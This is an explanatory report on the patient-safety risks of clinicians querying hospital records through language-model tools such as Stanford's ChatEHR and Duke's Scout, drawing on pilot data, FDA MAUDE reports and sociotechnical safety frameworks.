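# Patient-safety risks when clinicians query hospital records through language-model interfaces

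## How a clinician's question becomes an answer from the record

A record query tool lets a clinician ask questions about hospital records in ordinary language and has a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text) write the answer. Several university hospitals opened such tools to their staff in 2025, and the companies that sell hospital software are now adding their own. The questions are often short and practical. Penn Medicine's *Chart Hero* describes an assistant inside the record software of the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals. Penn Medicine reports that Tessa Cook, a radiologist there, can type "Have they had gastric bypass surgery?", which helps because the answer is not always obvious from the chart.

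Errors can harm patients because clinicians act on the answers. A doctor who wrongly concludes from the tool's answer that a patient takes no blood thinner may go ahead with a procedure, and the patient may bleed. The error could come from the wording of the question, the data the software retrieved, the model's writing, or the doctor's reading of the reply.

### What the record holds

An electronic health record (EHR) is the hospital's digital record of a patient, including notes, results, medicines and orders. Much of it is free text, such as a surgeon's account of an operation or a radiologist's report on a scan. Some of it is coded data, entries in fixed fields that a computer can sort and count, such as a potassium level, a drug and its dose, or a diagnosis picked from a standard list. The same fact often belongs in both places. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation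 of large language models in electronic health records*, point out that clinicians who once wrote a diagnosis only in their notes must now also enter it in a coded field, and that when they skip some of this work, the gaps tend to appear in the coded fields. Many charts also contain outside records, which arrive from other hospitals and practices through exchange networks, sometimes as PDFs that software has trouble reading.

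Before language models, clinicians got this information in a few ways. Each fixed screen showed one kind of data, such as laboratory results or medicines. A search box found notes that contained a particular word, so a search for "heart attack" could miss a note that used "myocardial infarction". For a question about many patients, a clinician usually had to ask an analyst to write a database query and send back a report. Reading a chart this way takes time. At the Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels, where Griot and his co-authors built their assistant, emergency physicians spent an average of 20 minutes per patient reviewing the available information before a consultation.

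### From question to decision

Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, give a typical question from ChatEHR, the tool Stanford Medicine built for its clinicians: "any recent chemotherapy for this patient?" "Recent" could mean the past three weeks or the past year, and the clinician may or may not count tablets taken at home as chemotherapy.

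Next the software must identify the patient and the data to search. A tool inside the EHR can identify the patient from the chart open on the screen, as ChatEHR does. In a separate chat window, the clinician may have to name the patient. Some tools also let the clinician restrict the search to certain dates or kinds of document.

The software then fetches the data, a step called retrieval. Most of the tools described here use FHIR, the standard format for outside software to read data from an EHR. The data source affects how up to date the answer is. *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), describes how the ChatEHR engineers began with the hospital's reporting database, which updates once a night. A chemotherapy infusion given this morning would not have appeared in it until the next day. The engineers tried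 to combine the nightly copy with a stream of live messages, found the two hard to reconcile, and moved to FHIR.

After retrieving parts of the record, the software combines them with the clinician's question and standing instructions that the hospital or vendor wrote. This combined text is the model's input. The most text a model can take in at once is its context window, which engineers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). The model generates its reply from the input and from patterns it learned in training, rather than copying out a field as a fixed screen does. The reply can therefore contain an unsupported claim, meaning one the record does not back, or leave out a relevant fact.

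The answer appears as ordinary prose or a list, in some tools with links to the source note or result. The clinician can then follow any links, read the chart independently, or act on the reply as it stands. In its training video, Stanford stresses that users must verify the output before basing a decision on it. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, a study of the tool that Duke Health built, Gao, Balu and colleagues describe the clinician's work as shifting from gathering information to verifying it.

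### One patient or many

The chemotherapy example is a chart question, a question about one patient's record. A population query concerns many patients and is answered from the hospital database. For example, a clinician might ask how many people on the wards tonight take a blood thinner and have failing kidneys, and who they are. The common design for population queries is text-to-SQL, in which the language model translates the question into SQL, the language analysts use to query databases, and the database runs the query. The clinician gets back a number or a table, sometimes with a sentence of explanation from the model.

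A clinician who doubts an answer about one patient can check that patient's notes. A count of 43 patients is harder to check because no single note supports it, and the clinician can't tell from the number alone whether the query left out a ward.

Stanford also uses an intermediate approach called "automations", which apply one fixed set of instructions to many charts in turn, without a clinician typing anything. Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*, a page from the research group behind the tool, describes one that screens 600 charts to find the 10 to 40 patients who may qualify for hospice care. Programmatic use of this kind makes up 60% of ChatEHR's usage, and the chat interface makes up the other 40%. The model still reads each chart separately, so the errors to look for are the same as when a clinician asks about a single chart, but they can recur across a long list of patients.

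### Three ways to put a chart in front of the model

Stanford's ChatEHR loads the record itself into the model's input. An earlier tool, SecureGPT, which the hospital launched in January 2024, made clinicians copy and paste chart text into a web page, which limited its use. ChatEHR opens as a tab in the EHR. The clinician first selects a time range and data sources, such as notes, laboratory results, medication orders and outside records, and the software sends the selected data to the model along with the question. Shah Lab reports that records can reach twenty million tokens. When a record exceeds the model's limit, the software splits it into chunks and processes them in parallel. Most answers arrive in under 20 seconds and the slowest take about 50. With large records, assembling the chart takes two-thirds of that time. The menu lets clinicians control what the model receives, but they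 can accidentally exclude a relevant document. For example, a clinician who sets the range to one year will not get an answer that depends on an operation from three years ago.

In Duke's Scout, a language model that Gao and colleagues call the orchestrator works out which sources a typed request needs and sends out sub-programs to find the relevant laboratory values, medicines and passages in notes. Simple requests take a fast path and complicated ones a slower path. If a user asks how a drug affected a patient's blood tests, Scout can first find when doctors ordered the drug and then look up the results from the weeks around those dates. Each claim in the answer carries a citation, and for notes an "evidence card" displays the passage that the software used. The answer can draw only on the sources that the orchestrator chooses, so if it does not search the pathology reports, the answer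 will leave out their findings.

The Saint-Luc assistant, which runs inside the hospital's Epic EHR, selects patient documents by rule. For every question, the software lists the patient's signed documents in date order, drops those addressed to the patient and those with little information, and adds up to 20 of the rest to the input, stopping at 50,000 characters (roughly 8,000 words). It always includes allergies, chronic conditions, medicines and immunizations from the coded fields, each with the date it was recorded. If the clinician switches on the Brussels health network, the software also adds the ten most recent discharge letters, consultation notes and imaging reports from elsewhere.

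Griot and colleagues describe their system as retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and gives them to a model before it writes. Their software searches only the hospital's own procedures and a selection of medical literature, which it indexes in advance. The patient's documents go straight into the model's input. The hospital runs the model, an open one called Qwen3-235B, on its own server. Each answer comes with a list of its source documents, which the clinician can click to open.

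### How far use has spread

All three hospitals published counts of their early use, and Stanford has updated its figures since.

| Tool | Period | Users | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatEHR (Stanford) | First three months from 9 September 2025 | 1,075 | 23,000 sessions |
| ChatEHR (Stanford) | As of July 2026 | More than 3,400 | More than 150,000 sessions |
| Scout (Duke) | 22 September to 31 December 2025 | 213 | 6,641 queries |
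| Saint-Luc assistant (Brussels) | 8 May to 13 October 2025 | 1,028 | 14,910 conversations |

The totals are in different units. Stanford's 23,000 "sessions" look closer to a count of questions than of sittings, because Shah and colleagues also count 16,427 conversations containing 23,633 replies from the model over nearly the same three months. The totals also make regular use look higher than it is. About 100 people a day used ChatEHR in its first months, Scout had around 70 weekly users at the end of its pilot, and 561 of the 1,028 at Saint-Luc used their assistant at least once a week.

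Clinicians mostly use these tools to find or summarize information in the record. At Saint-Luc, 36.8% of conversations began with a request for a specific piece of information and 26.5% with a request for a summary. At Duke, 54% of the questions involved a broad review or summary of the chart. But in 1,643 of the Saint-Luc conversations (11%), clinicians asked for help with a clinical decision.

Hospitals without their own engineers can now buy some of this. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI connected ChatGPT for Healthcare, its product for hospitals and health systems, to Epic's records. The sample questions in OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) include what has changed since the patient's last visit and which recent laboratory results need review before today's appointment. UCSF Health in San Francisco is the pilot partner. According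 to OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, each clinician signs in with a personal Epic account and can see only the charts that the account already permits. The link reads data through FHIR and cannot change the record, place orders or message patients. In the sample prompts the clinician identifies the patient by record number or full name. In some deployments ChatGPT can also run inside the EHR.

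Epic is building the same ability into its own software, which holds 43.7% of the acute-care EHR market (Fierce Healthcare, *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*, 2026). Clinicians already widely use summaries that appear without a question. Art, Epic's assistant for clinicians, prepares summaries at more than 300 health systems, and Epic reported that its chart summaries were used over 16 million times a month around February 2026. The ability to ask open questions is at an earlier stage. Epic began a pilot of "conversational chat within the chart" at Tampa General Hospital in March 2026 (Southwick, *Epic says AI charting for clinicians gets strong feedback*, 2026), and in August Fierce Healthcare still described voice interaction with Art as a feature that Epic was adding.

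Oracle Health, another large EHR vendor, is in a similar position. In August 2025 it released a new EHR for US outpatient practices that lets clinicians ask aloud for a patient's recent laboratory results and current medicines (Oracle, 2025). But in April 2026 one customer, Southwest General, was still waiting for chart search, which Oracle listed among the features the hospital would adopt as they became available.

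Microsoft's Dragon Copilot began as an assistant that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Microsoft says it also answers questions, with citations, from transcripts, notes and medical references. In March 2026 the company expanded the patient data and workplace information that the assistant can show clinicians as they work. TechTarget (2026) reports that more than 100,000 clinicians use the product, but that figure includes those who use it only to draft notes.

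### Hazards, incidents and harm

In patient safety, a hazard is a circumstance that could lead to patient harm, even if nothing has gone wrong. Saint-Luc found one during its pilot, when a doctor reported that an answer had left out pathology results. The hospital's FHIR system had not indexed them correctly, which was a hazard whether or not anyone asked about a biopsy.

An incident is an event that harmed or could have harmed a patient. In a hypothetical extension of the Saint-Luc case, a surgeon asks such a tool whether a biopsy found cancer, reads a reply that mentions none, and cancels the follow-up appointment. This is already an incident. If a colleague opens the pathology report that afternoon and rebooks the patient, it is a near miss, an incident that someone stopped before it caused harm. Harm is the injury or worsening of health that a patient actually suffers, which would occur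 here if no one caught the error and a tumor grew for months without treatment.

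## What past safety reports on health software can and cannot show

Record query tools are too new to have an incident history, but older health IT has a long one. Health IT is the software and equipment that people use to store, show and act on health information, including the EHR, the programs doctors use to order drugs, scan archives and bedside monitors. Manufacturers, clinicians and state authorities have all collected reports of trouble with it. These reports help show how a query tool might fail, but they show little about how often. They also differ on whether the trouble usually lies in the software or in how people use it.

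### Who reports to MAUDE

The main public collection in the United States is MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), the Food and Drug Administration's database of reports on suspected medical-device problems. Federal rules require manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals and nursing homes to report a death or serious injury to which a device may have contributed. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that could have hurt someone, while hospitals and nursing homes may choose whether to do so. These requirements apply to moderate- and high-risk devices. Doctors, patients and the public can also send reports voluntarily.

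*Postmarket Safety Surveillance of FDA-Cleared Prescription Digital Therapeutics* reports that manufacturers sent the FDA more than 4.4 million initial reports between September 2019 and December 2022. About two-thirds described malfunctions, more than 1.5 million described injuries, and just over 13,500 described deaths. About 71% of the reports met the FDA's 30-day deadline, and many of the others were late or had no valid date.

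A report has a few fixed fields and two free-text sections. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* lists fields that include the device, its manufacturer, the type of event (malfunction, injury, death or other), and the dates of the event and the report. One text section describes what happened, and the other contains the manufacturer's comments and any follow-up. The descriptions are short, and the writer often has a stake in the device. The FDA tells users of its data service to "assume all results are unvalidated".

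In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a single platform for reports on all the products it regulates. AuntMinnie's *FDA moves to quickly replace adverse event reporters* gave May 2026 as the date for MAUDE's replacement. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), notes that the launch does not change what companies must submit. The gaps in MAUDE that come from who reports and what they must report should therefore remain in the new system.

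### Searching it for health IT

The FDA did not design MAUDE for health IT, so researchers have to build their own searches. Most look for keywords in the fields for brand name, generic name and manufacturer. They can also search by product code, three letters the FDA assigns to each class of device, or by problem code, which classifies what went wrong.

Yao, Kang and colleagues, in *Exploring Health Information Technology Events from FDA MAUDE Database*, measured how well keywords and product codes identify reports about health IT. They ran a keyword filter over every report from 2008 to 2016, sampled about a tenth of the results, and had three experts decide which reports concerned health IT. Narrow keywords worked better than broad ones. Of 50 sampled reports with "EHR" in the searched fields, 49 were relevant, as were all 58 with "PACS", the usual abbreviation for a hospital's archive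 of scans. Only 28% of the reports that matched "computer" were relevant, and 9% of those that matched "picture archiving". Product codes varied just as much. For the code for patient monitors with alarms, 86% of reports were relevant, compared with 15% for the code for radiology image-processing systems.

These hit rates measure how much irrelevant material a term brings in, but not how many relevant reports it misses. That is harder to find out because someone would have to read the reports that the filter rejected. A keyword list also goes out of date as manufacturers' names and brands change, and it can miss names that reporters misspell.

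Problem codes identify health software failures only roughly. Between June and October 2026, the FDA counted 10,231 uses of the code "Computer Software Problem", which can apply to any device that runs software. Reporters used "Insufficient Device Problem Information" more often, 17,327 times.

The same event can also appear more than once, because a hospital and a manufacturer may both report it and either may send follow-ups. Yao and colleagues merged reports that shared a facility, distributor or manufacturer report number, but still found duplicates. Anyone repeating the analysis should expect to combine keywords with product codes, merge by report number, and then read the descriptions by hand.

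The search also determines which reports count as health IT. In the 2008 to 2016 sample, nearly 30% of the health IT reports carried the product code for patient monitors, while the keyword "EHR" accounted for about 2%. Findings about health IT in MAUDE are therefore largely about bedside monitors and imaging systems, and only in small part about the records that a query tool reads.

### 436 events and four deaths

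The keyword method goes back to a 2012 study by Farah Magrabi and her colleagues. They searched 899,768 MAUDE reports from January 2008 to July 2010 and retrieved 1,100. After they removed duplicates and unrelated reports, 678 remained, describing 436 separate events. Two coders sorted the events by type of problem and counted 712 problems, since one event could involve several.

The coders attributed 96% of the problems to the machine and 4% to the interaction between people and software. The existing classification had 32 categories, and the team had to add four more: software functionality, system configuration, interfaces with devices, and network configuration. Almost half of the events (46%) were hazardous circumstances. A patient was harmed in 46 events (11%), and the team linked four deaths to health IT problems. Such a link means that the software played some part in the reporter's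 account, but it does not establish that the patient would otherwise have lived.

Other counts of nearly the same material gave different results. In February 2010 the head of the FDA's device center told a public meeting that the agency had received 260 reports of health IT malfunctions in two years, including 44 injuries and six deaths. Magrabi's team put health IT at 0.1% of all MAUDE reports. Yao and colleagues, using a longer keyword list and nine years of data, found 0.69%, about seven times as much. Some of that rise may be real, since hospitals were installing a lot of software in those years, but the two searches also counted different things.

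The individual cases are more instructive than the totals. *Health IT for Patient Safety and Improving the Safety of Health IT* (Magrabi, Ong and Coiera, 2016) describes several reported to the FDA and elsewhere. In one, the orientation markers on a patient's CT images were reversed, and a surgeon operated on the wrong side of the head. In another, a prescribing system made users scroll through a very long menu with no intuitive order, and a patient received an excessive dose. In a third, a programming flaw caused an EHR to assign test results to the wrong patients, but only when it was processing large volumes of results, so testing with a handful of records would not have exposed it.

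In the CT case, the software displayed a plausible image with a plausible label, and a competent person acted on it. Query tools have the same problem, because a fluent sentence about the wrong side of the body reads just like a correct one.

### What clinicians report

Hospital staff write a different kind of report. They describe what happened on the ward, often in an internal system, and may report harmless events as well as serious ones.

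Palojoki, Saranto and colleagues (2021), in *Classification of Electronic Health Record–Related Patient Safety Incidents*, studied safety reports from a Finnish university hospital that began to replace its EHR in 2018. Staff there report anonymously, and the hospital trains and encourages them to report. The researchers read every report from 12 specialties, excluding psychiatry, for the six months before the change and the six months after it began. EHR-related reports rose from 82 to 501, while all other reports fell from 493 to 410, so part of the rise may come from staff paying more attention to the new software.

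Reviewers could classify 427 of the 501 reports; the other 74 contained too little information or might not have concerned the EHR at all. The largest group was 96 interface problems, in which data did not pass properly between systems. Thirty-nine of these arose between components of the same system, and 35 between different EHRs in an organization still running old and new software side by side. Medication functions accounted for 89 reports and usability for 73. Thirty of the usability reports described trouble finding data, a problem hospitals hope record query tools will solve. Only eight reports involved downtime, when all or part of the system is unavailable.

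*The Impact of Electronic Health Record Interoperability on Safety and Quality*, a systematic review, cites two analyses of American data. Howe and colleagues attributed 102 of 557 EHR-related safety events to poor exchange of data between systems, and Adams and colleagues attributed 209 of 2,625 incidents to the same cause. Most of the problems that reached a patient did no direct harm. These problems were more common between systems inside one facility than between the facility and outside providers. A query tool depends on the hospital's internal connections even when the clinician never asks for outside records.

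Some reports concern the patient's identity. ECRI, a US patient-safety nonprofit, reviewed 171 health IT events that its member facilities submitted in nine weeks, and in 11% of them someone had retrieved the wrong record. In Sweden, Jabin, Pan and Nilsson identified 120 problems with patient details in 90 incidents (*Characterizing patient details-related challenges from health information technology-related incident reports*, 2024). They chose their reports partly by following leads from one source to the next, so their work shows what forms such problems take but not how common they are.

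Collections of this kind differ widely in the share of incidents that harmed someone. Adams and colleagues also reviewed medication errors, and *Exploring the Use of Persuasive System Design Principles* cites their results. The table's Pennsylvania figures come from Magrabi, Ong and Coiera, and its Maryland figure comes from a clinical alert by the state's health department (Maryland DHMH, 2015).

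| Collection | What it contains | Events with harm |
|---|---|---|
| MAUDE, January 2008 to July 2010 | 436 health IT events | 46 (11%), including four deaths |
| Pennsylvania hospitals, 2004 to 2012 | 3,099 EHR-related reports | 15 (0.5%) |
| ECRI members, nine weeks | 124 events with a harm score | 8 (6%) |
| Adams and colleagues | 1,508 medication errors involving IT | 750 (50%) |
| Maryland | 8 events involving IT | 5 deaths |

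The collections in this table contain different kinds of events, so the table doesn't show that health IT is a hundred times more dangerous in one place than in another. The Pennsylvania collection consists mostly of near misses, more than 2,700 of them. In Maryland's eight events, something had gone badly wrong, and the department did not regard the software as the immediate cause of any of the deaths. In one, a doctor ordered remote heart monitoring through the computer but never mentioned it to the nurse, seemingly on the assumption that she would notice it there.

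The wording of a reporting form also affects how many health IT problems are reported. After Pennsylvania's form began asking about health IT, Grissinger, of the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority, counted 889 medication-error reports in the first half of 2016 that listed it as a contributing factor. In all of 2011, a record year at the time, the authority had received 1,142 EHR-related reports of all kinds.

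ECRI also cites a 2017 systematic review in which 53% of the studies associated health IT problems with patient harm or death. This figure does not show how many incidents cause harm, because a study can be counted even if it reports only one injured patient. The review is more useful for explaining how these problems affect care. Use errors and poor screens kept information from clinicians and led them to wrong decisions, while faults in access, configuration and software updates delayed care.

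### Why the sources disagree about human error

In the MAUDE study, 96% of the problems were with the machine. In the review of medication errors by Adams and colleagues, 1,468 of the 1,508 errors involving IT (97%) were related to usability, which covers data entry, alerts and how well the software fits the work. The two findings appear to contradict each other.

Much of the difference comes from who writes the report. A manufacturer has a legal duty to report malfunctions and learns about them from its own engineers and customers, but it may never hear that a doctor clicked the wrong line. A nurse or pharmacist sees the wrong click but can't see the code behind it. Most of the Pennsylvania reports, for example, described a person who entered the wrong data or failed to enter any, and only a few described a technical failure.

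The software also differs. A patient monitor can stop transmitting without anyone touching it, while an ordering program does little until someone types, so its failures nearly always involve a user.

Differences in how coders classify events account for some of the remaining variation. If a patient receives an excessive dose because of a badly ordered menu, one coder could file the event as a software design flaw, another as a usability problem, and a third, reading a brief description, as a prescriber's mistake, even though all three have the same facts.

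These labels would have the same problem in reports about a query tool. An engineer would have reported the pathology omission at Saint-Luc as an indexing fault. If a surgeon had cancelled a follow-up because of it, a colleague on the ward might have reported that the surgeon failed to check the chart. Neither the 96% nor the 97% is a sound basis for dividing a safety budget between the model and training for its users.

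### Reports and recalls of AI devices

Reports about medical devices that use machine learning (software that learns patterns from data) are more relevant, though these devices are still quite unlike a record query tool. Researchers have classified 266 MAUDE events involving such devices from January 2015 to October 2021. Manufacturers reported 241 of them. Harm occurred in 43 of the 266 events (16%), two of which involved deaths.

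In 82% of the events, the main problem lay in the data going into the device. Most of these data problems were mechanical: parts moved unexpectedly or broke, or scans stopped halfway. A single model of mammography machine was involved in 184 of the 266 events, and only 25 events came down to an error by the algorithm. These results don't prove that AI fails mostly because of its inputs, and none of them transfer to software that reads notes.

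The findings about use are more relevant. Problems with how people used a device made up only 7% of events, but 10 of those 18 events harmed a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 in which the device itself was at fault, a relative risk of 4.2. Reporting rules may explain part of the difference, since manufacturers must report malfunctions that hurt nobody, while harmless misuse is unlikely to be noticed. The estimate is also rough because it is based on only 18 use problems.

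Five of the use problems involved a consumer heart-rhythm device that reported a normal rhythm to people who were having heart attacks. The result may have been correct, because the device does not detect heart attacks and a rhythm can be normal during one. One owner delayed going to hospital because, in that person's words, the device "said nothing was wrong". The problem was that the owner took a narrow result as broad reassurance. A clinician who reads "no anticoagulant found in the medication list" as "this patient takes no blood thinner" makes the same inference.

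Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by the end of August 2024. Of these, 43 (4.8%) had been recalled, at a median of 458 days after authorization. The researchers then matched the devices to MAUDE reports and to safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries.

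Of the 31 devices with a recorded usage problem, meaning that people did not use the device as its manufacturer expected, 12 (39%) had a recall. After adjustment for other characteristics, their hazard of recall was about 3.3 times that of devices without such a problem. The 95% credible interval, the range in which the true value probably lies, ran from 0.97 to 10.71, so the data are just compatible with no difference. The study compares devices rather than incidents, and it cannot establish that the usage problems prompted the recalls.

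Devices without a supporting clinical study were recalled more often (17 of 218, or 7.8%) than devices with one (13 of 505, or 2.6%). Standalone software was recalled less often (14 of 664 products, or 2.1%) than software combined with hardware (29 of 239, or 12.1%). This lower rate could mean that pure software, including query tools, is safer, or equally that a wrong output is harder to notice than a broken machine.

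For 22 of the 43 recalled devices in the same data, Ren and colleagues found neither a MAUDE report nor a European notice, which should worry anyone who relies on reports for early warning.

### No reports yet about record query tools

None of these studies contains a report about a record query tool, which is unsurprising given their dates. The 266 machine-learning events end in October 2021 and the recall data in August 2024, but the tools at Saint-Luc, Stanford and Duke opened to clinicians only in 2025. The Finnish and Pennsylvania reports are older still.

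A report filed since then could be hard to find. A reporter might code a missing biopsy result as "Computer Software Problem", a category with thousands of reports about other equipment, and searching by brand name works only if the searcher knows the brand. Some reports will never reach the database because it covers only devices, and much EHR software is not legally a device. Hospitals built the three best-documented query tools themselves, so their own staff are the people most likely to learn of an error.

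The best public evidence of query tools failing in use therefore comes from developers' accounts of their own pilots, such as the account of the pathology omission at Saint-Luc. The absence of reports in MAUDE is not evidence that the tools are safe, and a vendor who cites it as evidence should have to explain who would have filed a report.

Work to close part of this gap has begun. In November 2026, ECRI said it would work with the FDA to track how AI medical devices perform in hospitals and was looking for US hospitals to help develop the method (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). That work may not cover query tools that fall outside the definition of a device.

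### What no pile of reports can give

MAUDE cannot show how often a device causes problems because it does not record how many times people used the device. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension*, an analysis of a treatment for high blood pressure, gives this as the reason nobody can use the database to calculate incidence or compare the safety of rival products. Ten reports about a tool clinicians have used 150,000 times look the same as ten reports about one they have used 7,000 times. The analysis adds that publicity can prompt reports and that a report cannot prove that the device caused the problem.

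Query tools log every question, so a hospital could supply the number of uses missing from safety reports. It could then calculate reports per thousand questions, but this would still not be the error rate, because people report only the errors they notice and think are worth reporting.

Incident reports lack patient numbers, and national estimates do not fill that gap. Magrabi and colleagues mention an estimate by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality that fully adopted EHRs would cause 60,000 or more adverse events a year, but the agency based it on error rates in other industries. They also describe a direct measurement of outcomes at Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, where the mortality rate was 2.8% in the 13 months before a new electronic ordering system and 6.6% in the five months after. Such a comparison includes patient numbers and can reveal harm that no single report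 would capture, but it cannot rule out the effects of other changes over the same months.

Safety reports are also incomplete for reasons other than the definition of a device. Magrabi and colleagues argue that "hold harmless" clauses, which protect software vendors from lawsuits, limit customers' freedom to raise software errors in public. Yao and colleagues observe that staff may also file a software problem as a medication error or a fall without realizing that software contributed.

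Errors that nobody notices are the hardest gap to close in safety reports. *NIMIS '<' Symbol Incident* (2018), from Ireland's national health service, the Health Service Executive, describes one. The service's imaging system had been dropping the "less than" sign when it passed radiology reports to other software. A narrowing of an artery that the radiologist recorded as "<50%" would have reached the referring doctor as "50%". The sentence still made sense, so the doctor would have had no reason to question it. The service discovered the fault in July 2017 and classed it as an incident because it could have led doctors to the wrong decision.

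AHRQ, the same US agency, published the case of a woman transferred from one hospital to another with her scans on a disk. The receiving surgeon concluded that she had had a stroke and admitted her to the stroke unit. The next day a neurologist scrolled further through the disk and found more recent images, which showed bleeding around the brain, the reason for the transfer. She had urgent surgery and improved after a long rehabilitation. If the neurologist had stopped scrolling a little earlier, the delay would have been longer, and perhaps no one would have known that the newer images existed.

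### Old problems and their likely counterparts

Reports on older software are still a good starting point for a list of things to test. The left-hand column of this table lists problems reported with earlier health IT or, in one row, with a machine-learning device. The right-hand column describes how a similar fault could appear in a record query tool. These descriptions are inferences, and no incident report yet confirms any of these failures.

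| Reported problem | Query-tool failure it suggests (inference) |
|---|---|
| A surgeon relied on older scans while newer ones sat on the same disk (AHRQ) | The software retrieves an earlier report and misses the latest, and the answer presents the old finding as current |
| An imaging system dropped the "<" sign from reports (HSE) | Conversion of a note or PDF to text loses a symbol or decimal point before the model reads it, and the linked source text has the same defect |
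| An EHR assigned results to the wrong patients under heavy load (Magrabi and colleagues) | The answer is faithful to the chart, but the chart contains another patient's result |
| A doctor took a phone call, returned to the wrong record and prescribed for the wrong patient (Magrabi and colleagues) | A separate chat window still refers to the previous patient when the clinician asks the next question |
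| Data failed to pass between parts of one EHR (Palojoki and colleagues) | A whole class of documents never reaches the model, and the answer gives no sign of the gap |
| Privacy settings hid an HIV result from the treating doctor (Magrabi and colleagues) | The tool respects the clinician's permissions and omits a restricted result without mentioning that one exists |
| Reversed markers on CT images led to surgery on the wrong side (Magrabi and colleagues) | The model swaps left and right in a summary |
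| An EHR displayed weight in pounds to staff who worked in kilograms (Magrabi and colleagues) | The model drops or confuses a unit, or a database query averages values recorded in different units |
| A long, badly ordered menu led to an excessive dose (Magrabi and colleagues) | In a population query, the model picks a similar but wrong drug or diagnosis code, and the count looks reasonable |
| Prescribers wrongly assumed that software would warn them of drug interactions (Magrabi and colleagues) | A clinician assumes that a summary would have mentioned anything dangerous |
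| Owners of a heart-rhythm device took "normal" to mean no heart attack | A clinician takes "none found" to mean that the patient does not have the condition |

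## Finding the hazards with sociotechnical frameworks

Old incident reports suggest what to test in a record query tool, but they cover only failures that somebody noticed and wrote down. Safety researchers use sociotechnical frameworks to look for other failures. These frameworks treat safety as a product of software, people, workflow and organization together. A hospital team considers how problems in each part of the framework could lead to a wrong answer or decision.

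Suppose a doctor is about to perform a lumbar puncture, in which a needle goes into the lower back to collect spinal fluid. If the patient has recently had an anticoagulant, or blood thinner, the needle could cause bleeding in the spinal canal, which can press on the nerves and leave the patient unable to walk. The doctor types, "Has this patient had an anticoagulant in the last 48 hours?" The tool replies that the patient has had none, but a nurse injected enoxaparin, a common anticoagulant, the evening before.

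### Eight places to look for the cause

*A new sociotechnical model for studying health information technology* (Sittig and Singh, 2010) divides the setting in which people use health IT into eight dimensions. Each suggests a different explanation for a wrong answer from a language-model interface.

**Hardware and software** are the equipment and programs that run clinical applications. The connection that copies doses from the ward's medication system might have stalled at six in the evening, so the tool would have searched a record that lacked the injection.

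**Clinical content** is the text, numbers and images that make up the "language" of those applications. In a query tool, it includes the hospital's standing instructions to the model and any list of drugs that count as anticoagulants. If that list included warfarin and the newer tablets but not injections, the software would miss enoxaparin. The language model fits awkwardly into a scheme from 2010 because it is software but also contains a great deal of drug information that nobody at the hospital wrote or reviewed.

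**The human-computer interface** is everything users can see, touch or hear. Suppose the tool, like ChatEHR, has a menu of data sources, and it is still set to notes only from the doctor's last search. The tool would then not search the separate medication record where nurses log each dose, and its reply might not mention the omission.

**People** include developers as well as users. A developer might have built the search around current prescriptions, which would miss a one-time dose that a nurse had already given. But the doctor might assume that the tool reads the log of doses.

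**Workflow and communication** are the steps staff take to carry out care. On a busy night, the nurse might have put off logging the injection until the end of the shift. If the doctor asks before then, the tool's answer will match the record but be wrong. Singh, Ash and Sittig (2013) argue in *Safety Assurance Factors for Electronic Health Record Resilience (SAFER)* for defining EHR-related errors from the viewpoint of users rather than manufacturers. In this case, a manufacturer could fairly report that its software had worked correctly, even though the doctor had the wrong information.

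**Internal organizational features** are the hospital's policies, procedures and culture. Policy may require doctors to check the dose log themselves before any spinal procedure, but senior colleagues may have come to accept the tool's reply instead. Perhaps nobody is responsible for keeping the drug list up to date.

**External rules and regulations** can keep information out of the record. Dutch patients, for example, must agree before their family doctor's records can pass to an after-hours doctor, and only 23% of the population had agreed by June 2014 (Bowden and Coiera, 2017, *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records*). A similar rule could hide an anticoagulant that another clinic had given.

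**Measurement and monitoring** cover how the hospital tracks the intended and unintended effects of its software. If the hospital counts users and questions but never compares answers with the dose log, an error that began for another reason can recur for months.

Sittig and Singh describe the dimensions as interdependent, with no order or hierarchy. The incomplete drug list is a fault in content, but it may have lasted because no one was responsible for it and the doctor could not see it on the screen. Repairs also affect several dimensions at once. *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting* gives the example of a separate window for critical alerts, an apparently simple interface change that requires thought about all eight dimensions. If the hospital displayed the drug list beside each answer, someone would have to maintain it, and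 doctors would have to learn what to do when a drug was missing.

Singh, Ash and Sittig used the dimensions to plan the SAFER guides, self-assessment checklists for hospitals. They planned to cover nine high-risk areas, including patient identification, test results, downtime and the transfer of data between systems, and expected each guide to start with about seven to ten items per dimension. The 2013 plan did not include free-text questions to a language model as an area, but several of the nine areas, especially data transfer, affect what such a tool can find.

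### Unsafe technology or unsafe use

Singh and Sittig's 2015 Health IT Safety framework sorts problems by their relation to the technology. Its three domains are safe health IT, safe use of health IT, and the use of health IT to improve safety (Vuokko, Vakkuri and Palojoki, 2022, *Preliminary Exploration of Main Elements for Systematic Classification Development*).

In the anticoagulant case, the stalled connection is unsafe technology, which the hospital's engineers or the vendor must repair. The habit of skipping the dose log is unsafe use, which the department's leaders must address. To use technology to improve safety, the hospital's computers could, for instance, compare the day's spinal procedures with the dose log and warn the team, whether or not anyone has used the query tool.

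This sorting helps a hospital assign work and decide what to measure. A committee of the National Quality Forum, a US organization that reviews healthcare quality measures, adopted a three-domain framework to organize possible safety measures and find gaps. Sittig and Singh later extended the sociotechnical approach to AI in *Recommendations to ensure safety of AI in real-world clinical care* (2024). The trade magazine Sleep Review quoted Singh as calling for local governance and testing "to ensure safe AI and safe use of AI".

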